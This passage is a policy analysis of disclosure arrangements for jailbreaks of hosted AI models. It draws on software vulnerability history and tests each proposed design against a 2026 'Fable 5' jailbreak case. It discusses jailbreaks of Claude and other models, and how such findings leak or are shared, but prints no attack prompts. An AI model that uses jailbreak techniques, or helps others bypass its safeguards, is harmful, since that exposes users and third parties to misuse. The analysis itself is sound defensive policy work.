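Cary and Del Rosso traced where a report goes after it reaches the ministry. The regulation requires the ministry to share it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency centre. CNCERT/CC shares its database with partner organisations, officially so that they can protect their customers. The partners include a contractor for the Chinese army and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Intelligence officers can therefore learn of a flaw before the vendor patches it.

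It is harder to show that they have used particular reports in attacks. Microsoft observed in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, and called the regulation a "likely" cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded from Microsoft's report that fears of stockpiling had probably come true. But Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that Microsoft's data covered less than a year, too short a period to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) was more definite, telling Congress that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

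As early as 2017, the security firm Recorded Future found signs that a database run by China's Ministry of State Security had delayed publishing critical flaws so that hackers could use them. The ministry also receives reports of flaws from 151 private companies, at least 1,955 a year in total by Cary and Del Rosso's count. Cary and Del Rosso consider it almost certain that the ministry evaluates these flaws for use in attacks. The companies report under a separate arrangement, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the 48-hour rule.

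Together, these findings are strong evidence that Chinese spies can see the reports and fairly good evidence that they use some of them. Log4j is not an example, as CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j* reported that the board found no sign that the Chinese government knew of the flaw early.

If Alibaba had followed the 48-hour rule, the ministry would have known by November 26, almost two weeks before the flaw became public. The ministry could then have told Chinese companies how to protect themselves or passed the flaw to its hackers, and neither Alibaba nor Apache could have controlled which it did. The United States also has a process for keeping some flaws secret, but it has no comparable rule requiring companies to report the flaws they find to the government.

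### Microsoft warned security firms in advance

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given selected security firms details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches. The firms use the time to update their antivirus programs and network filters so that these can recognise an attack on the day criminals learn of the flaw.

In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft learned the details there and released patches on July 8, but it later said attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws by July 7. The patches were incomplete, and Microsoft issued emergency updates about two weeks later. Attackers broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China.

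Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, which belongs to the programme, said members had received warnings on June 24, July 3 and July 7. He thought the most likely explanation was a leak from one of the members. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating this possibility. Some members were Chinese companies, which might have had to share what they learned with their government under the 48-hour rule.

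The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a leak. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves or heard something about the demonstration in May. Microsoft still took the risk seriously, and in August 2025 it stopped giving some firms in China code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. It began sending them only a general description when the patch came out. Microsoft had already expelled a Chinese member in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

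Microsoft's programme has presumably also stopped many attacks, but nobody can easily count attacks that failed because an antivirus company had a day's warning. The SharePoint case therefore can't show that advance sharing does more harm than good. But it suggests giving each recipient only what it needs. A firm that writes detection rules may need to know what an attack looks like but may not need a working copy of it.

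### Do the lessons apply to jailbreaks?

A hosted model should be quicker to protect than ordinary software, since its users don't have to install anything. Schoen measured how long browser makers took to write a fix and then to release it. For Google's Chrome, the fix took about 5 days and the release another 25. For WebKit, which Apple's Safari uses, the fix took about 12 days and the release another 61. A developer that runs its own model can skip most of the wait between fix and release.

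When a company other than the developer hosts a model, the host may have to install the repair, as AWS presumably does with a new Claude classifier on Bedrock. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described the same problem in ordinary software, where a supplier finishes a patch but the companies that build on its product have not yet included it. Project Zero responded by announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it had done so, without details, so that those companies would know to expect a patch. For jailbreaks, a private message from the developer to its few hosts would serve the same purpose.

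These differences are reasons for a deadline shorter than 90 days. Anthropic trained its classifier in less than three weeks, although it had an exceptional reason to hurry. A month might be enough to fix a narrow jailbreak, but a universal one could take longer.

A set publication date suits jailbreaks, which may never have a final fix. Project Zero used to negotiate with vendors over whether a flaw counted as fixed. It stopped making publication depend on the answer partly because vendors increasingly use measures other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. It is similarly hard to decide whether a new safety classifier counts as a fix, but with a set date the developer and the reporter don't have to agree that blocking 99% of attempts is good enough.

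Disclosure on that date would have to be different for hosted models, though. Project Zero has argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because turning a typical report into a real attack takes much more work. With a jailbreak, an attacker may only have to copy a prompt. Customers also need the details less, since they have no update to install. The reporter could publish a general description and withhold the prompt, but this would put less pressure on the developer than full publication puts on a software company.

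A deadline could also push a developer towards a bad repair. In the economic model, the vendor pays for hurrying, but when a hastily trained classifier blocks harmless requests, much of the harm falls on honest users. It may be better to let the developer block broadly at first and then give it time to narrow the filter.

The danger of leaks is almost the same for hosted AI models, but a developer can often warn fewer organizations. Microsoft warned dozens of security firms because they protected customers' own computers. For a jailbreak that works only on Fable 5, Anthropic and three cloud companies can protect nearly everyone. Open-weight models are closer to Log4j because there are many independent copies.

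Software history offers the least guidance on the risk that mattered most in June, when the government took Fable 5 away from its users. The main fear about telling a government early has been that spies would use the flaw. China's ministry punished Alibaba for reporting the Log4j flaw late, and US officials complained that Intel hadn't told them about the flaws in its processors, but neither government took the affected product away from users. None of these cases shows how often that would happen if hosts regularly reported jailbreaks to officials.

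## What reporting arrangements have been proposed, and how would each have handled the Fable 5 finding?

Researchers, a think tank and AI companies have proposed ways to handle jailbreak reports, some well before June 2026. The proposals differ mainly in who receives a report first and who judges its severity. The Fable 5 finding is a hard test for all of them because Amazon had the jailbreak within two days of the model's release, Anthropic and the officials disagreed about how serious it was, and Amazon was both a large investor in Anthropic and a competitor. This section assumes that Amazon's researchers finished their tests on June 11, the day Andy Jassy spoke to officials, and counts that date as day 1.

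### Telling the developer first, with a deadline

Anthropic follows this design when it finds flaws in other people's software. It promises to notify the maintainer as soon as possible. It then aims to publish the details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. It may depart from these dates, for example when the maintainer is making progress towards a fix.

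If Amazon had treated Anthropic the same way, it could have published its finding on July 11 if it rated the jailbreak as serious, or on July 26 if it didn't. Anthropic had its new classifier by June 30, so it would have met either date if it had worked as fast without an export ban. Customers would have kept access to Fable 5 in the meantime.

The design is weakest when the developer thinks there is little to fix, which was Anthropic's position in June. A deadline works only if the developer expects the finder to publish. Publishing would have risked helping attackers and hurting Amazon's investment in Anthropic, so Anthropic might reasonably have doubted that Amazon would do it. A promise to send the report to CAISI on day 30 would be a more credible threat. CAISI would then receive written evidence with Anthropic's answer attached.

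Officials could rightly object that a month is far too long to wait when a finding is grave, such as a jailbreak that exposes unknown flaws in hospital software. A policy could shorten the deadline in emergencies, as Project Zero does when attackers are already using a flaw. That test is fairly easy to apply because it depends on evidence of attacks. An exception for "severe" jailbreaks would be harder to apply, since Anthropic and Amazon might have disagreed about whether the Fable 5 finding qualified.

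### Sharing among developers

Amazon and Anthropic already had a private channel for such findings. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose March 2025 sharing agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives jailbreaks as an example of what members may share. It lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the three big cloud hosts are all represented, although they joined as developers. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026.

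Forum members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and detecting threats. Google, for example, may not use a Claude jailbreak to win customers for Gemini. The list doesn't include telling a government, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. But the limits apply to companies that receive a finding, and Amazon made the Fable 5 finding itself, so they would probably not have stopped Jassy from raising it with officials.

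Amazon could have used this channel to tell Anthropic and the other four members on June 11. OpenAI could have checked the same day whether the technique got past GPT-5.5's safeguards. There is no public account of whether Amazon used the channel. Companies outside the Forum, such as SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, would have heard nothing, though the Forum plans a trial with other leading developers.

The six companies could agree among themselves that a jailbreak was minor without anyone else finding out. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year of sharing but doesn't say how many jailbreaks members exchanged or how quickly they fixed them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum proposed a severity rating in November. A common rating would make it harder for members to call a serious finding minor,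 but only if outsiders could see the results.

The Forum defends its approach by arguing that companies stop sharing information when they expect to be punished for it. On May 12, four weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, the Forum warned against arrangements in which sharing information triggers a legal duty to report. The export controls must have strengthened companies' fear of punishment. The Forum would send serious incidents to the authorities and leave near-misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing. This is sensible for minor jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak that nobody has used also looks like an early warning sign, so officials might not hear about it until after an attack.

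### A standing intake in government

In late June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. Their staff would test and grade each jailbreak, inform other agencies and decide when it was safe to publish. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead, because this can change quickly. Anthropic's defences did well in January 2026, but in February the UK's AISI developed a stronger method of attacking closed models.

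Under this plan, Jassy's warning would have gone to people who could test it rather than to the Treasury Secretary. With Amazon's prompts and code, CAISI could probably have repeated Anthropic's comparison with eight other models within a few days.

Officials would also have had more responses to choose from. CNAS lists two options between repairing the flaw and withdrawing the model: correcting the safeguards more broadly and limiting access to users with verified identities. Limiting access might have been a useful compromise in June, since a hospital that had proved its identity could have kept using Fable 5. But Anthropic would have needed time to set up the checks.

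CNAS doesn't say how soon the developer should be told about a vulnerability. If CAISI and the NSA had tested the jailbreak for a week before telling Anthropic, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale without a fix for that week.

The NSA's role is a bigger problem. It had already examined Amazon's findings in June, and it reportedly wanted export controls before the model came out. A permanent process might have reached the same verdict more slowly. CNAS concedes that its process "would not make decisions for the government" and promises only a more reliable assessment of the threat. That would still have been useful, because the Commerce Department would have found it awkward to ignore a written finding that eight other models could do the same work, though the plan would have allowed it to.

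Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argued in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that a technically capable agency should work closely with developers, alongside outside audits and legal liability. She would have each company's most capable models assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter, because companies are under pressure to rush tests before a release. The government would then depend less on tips from a developer's business partners, but a quarterly assessment could easily have missed the jailbreak that Amazon found two days after launch.

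Dario Amodei had called for something similar earlier in June, before the dispute. He wanted testing and audits to be mandatory, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. If that had been the law, officials would have needed an outside assessment before restricting Fable 5.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), would have a coordinator receive reports of dangerous new AI capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies able to prepare defences. It only partly fits the Fable 5 case, because the government already knew what the underlying model could do, and Amazon's report was about who could get the model to do it.

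### An independent clearinghouse

In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* presented *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. The paper identified three obstacles to fixing AI flaws: researchers had no habit of reporting them, few places to send reports and no legal protection. Myers, writing for Stanford University, reported that the group also wanted a "Disclosure Coordination Center" and was discussing a trial with possible partners.

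Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a more detailed plan for jailbreaks in August 2026. Their clearinghouse would accept reports year-round from users and outside researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade each jailbreak on a scale written with the developers' help, and ask outside specialists to check the model's answers. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Developers would fund rewards for the reporters. For each model, the clearinghouse would also publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long they took to fix.

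It is unclear whether the clearinghouse would grade a jailbreak before notifying anyone. If it had forwarded Amazon's report immediately, Anthropic and the government would both have heard on June 11, roughly as they did, but both would have received the same written evidence. If it had graded the report first, they would have heard a few days later and received a rating from someone with no shares in Anthropic. For a disputed finding like this one, the rating would have been worth the wait, but a jailbreak already in use would require notice on the first day.

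The embargo is the plan's weak point because the clearinghouse could bind developers and researchers by contract but couldn't stop a government from using its powers. Officials told of the finding on Thursday could still have restricted the model on Friday. Agencies could promise to wait for the rating unless an attack was under way, but that promise would be hard to enforce. Supporters could reply that officials had heard early anyway in June, by phone from an interested party, and that a clearinghouse would at least have given them better evidence.

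A grader may also be too lenient with the companies that fund its rewards. Published figures would offer some protection, since a clearinghouse that had rated a jailbreak as minor would have to explain that rating if the jailbreak were later used in an attack. Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers that grade their own reports to let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include the decision. Amazon could have appealed to such an expert if it thought Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak too quickly.

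### How CERT/CC's notices turned out

CERT/CC's handling of the two jailbreaks of 2025 is the closest thing to a trial of the clearinghouse idea. David Kuzsmar reported one and Jacob Liddle the other.

The companies' public response was poor. Of the seven listed in the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) record, only DeepSeek had sent a statement, dated three weeks after it was notified. CERT/CC had received none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. CERT/CC nevertheless wrote in its summary that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Some may have replied without wanting CERT/CC to publish the answer, but outsiders can't tell which companies fixed their services.

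CERT/CC's list of notified companies also omits Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the affected services, and Amazon, whose AWS was selling Claude at the time. CERT/CC may have contacted them in another way, or assumed that the developers would.

Still, there is no evidence in the record that the techniques leaked before CERT/CC published. No government took a model off the market either, although a US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sponsors CERT/CC. That is only mildly reassuring for a case like Fable 5, because officials had little reason to intervene in 2025. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low-severity on their own, and models then were much less capable of hacking.

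With the same 50 days' notice, a report made on June 11, 2026, would have become public on July 31, a month after Anthropic had its new classifier. CERT/CC could not have forced Anthropic to build the classifier.

### FLARE-AI

On July 1, 2026, the day Fable 5 went back on sale, a group that included several researchers from the 2025 paper released FLARE-AI, a free online tool for reporting flaws in any AI model. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues had first compared 12 existing reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (2026). Three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 questions to 53, and the researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports to their competitors. Filling in the forms to warn a dozen organisations might take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built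 One* (2026).

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool doesn't accept such material and directs people who have it to the proper authorities. Other reporters fill in six to 30 fields. The tool then suggests recipients based on the answers, and the reporter chooses which of them get the report.

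Reports could go to CERT/CC, whose specialists review each one and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also assign the flaw a CVE number and publish a notice. The university also lists platforms that host models as possible recipients, so a report about Claude could in principle go to AWS as well as Anthropic.

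In July the tool was still a demonstration. It delivered reports to only a few organisations, and people had to download their reports and send them to the rest themselves. Its designers had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they list nobody from Amazon or Microsoft.

FLARE-AI would have let Amazon make the most important decision, which was whom to tell and in what order. Its researchers could have sent the report to Anthropic, a government agency or both. Longpre and colleagues deliberately designed the tool this way so that reporters keep control and there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. The design suits a lone researcher who doesn't know where to send a report. Amazon already knew how to reach both Anthropic and the White House,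 so a rule about whom to tell would have helped it more than a better reporting form.

### The same finding under each design

Of these arrangements, only the Forum's channel and CERT/CC's service were operating in June. Developers could also have received private reports with a deadline, but there is no public sign that Amazon set one. Neither the CNAS process nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse appears to exist yet. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is planning a reporting system that would cover jailbreaks, and Gold Eagle handles ordinary software flaws. The table assumes that each arrangement was fully working and that Amazon followed it.

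| Design | Who knows on day 1 | Who grades the jailbreak | Who could order action on day 1 | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer first, with a deadline | Amazon and Anthropic | Each company for itself | Nobody | Delay, if Anthropic thinks the finding is minor |
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic and up to four other members | Each company for itself | Nobody | Suppression, because outsiders never hear |
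| Government intake (CNAS) | Amazon, CAISI and the NSA; Anthropic when they choose | CAISI and the NSA | The Commerce Department, once informed | Overreaction |
| Clearinghouse, notifying at once | Amazon, the clearinghouse, Anthropic and government bodies | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists | The Commerce Department, if notified | Overreaction before the grade is ready, or a leak |
| FLARE-AI, sent only to CERT/CC | Amazon and CERT/CC | CERT/CC's reviewers | Nobody | Delay, if the developer doesn't respond |

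None of these designs lets the body that receives reports order a repair or a withdrawal. The Commerce Department had that power in June and would have kept it under all of them, so it could have acted once it learned of the finding. The designs that withhold reports from officials on day 1 would probably have prevented the export controls that week, but only if Jassy had not mentioned the finding on his call.

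A more serious jailbreak would have changed the result. Suppose the same technique had let anyone find unknown vulnerabilities in the software that runs power stations. A private report to Anthropic could have produced a fix within weeks, but the power companies would have had no warning if criminals found the technique first, and Amazon had found it in only two days. The government intake would then have been the safest of the five arrangements, because officials could have alerted the power companies at once. Amazon had to choose a route on June 11, before anyone had tested the technique on harder code, so nobody could yet be sure how serious the jailbreak was.

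### Do hosts need rules of their own?

These designs are mostly meant for independent researchers or developers. A researcher may need legal protection, payment, anonymity or just to know where to send the report. Amazon needed none of these. It had a financial stake in the developer, customers' records and a chief executive who could raise the finding with the White House.

A host's rules would therefore have to cover its executives as well as its researchers. A security team can't keep a jailbreak confidential for 30 days if the chief executive is free to tell officials about it. The contractual duty suggested earlier, to tell the developer about any report to a government, could apply to everyone at the host and require them to give both the developer and the government written evidence the same day. Outside researchers need such a rule less, because an email from one of them is much less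 likely to trigger an export ban within a day.

Hosts also need to receive reports. The clearinghouse plan mentions notifying "affected labs", meaning developers. If an outside researcher reported a Claude jailbreak, AWS might not be told, even though it may have to install the fix and it deletes the relevant logs after 30 days. The clearinghouse should probably notify every company that runs the model, although this would slightly increase the risk of leaks.

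Evidence of misuse needs separate handling because it includes a customer's records and perhaps the victims' data. FLARE-AI can send one report to many recipients, which works well for a description of a jailbreak but badly for private records. The host could describe the technique to everyone affected and give the records only to those who need them to investigate.

Special rules could discourage hosts from looking for flaws. No law appears to require Amazon to look for jailbreaks in Claude, so it could look less hard if reporting them became burdensome. The risk seems small for Amazon, which has lawyers, security staff and its own reasons to find flaws in a model it sells. It is greater for a company with a handful of employees that hosts open-weight models. The strictest rules could apply only to hosts that own part of the developer or sell competing models.

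A rule could not sensibly forbid a host from answering officials who ask about a model, as they did in one account of Amazon's call. It could require the host to answer in writing and send the developer a copy, unless the officials were investigating the developer.
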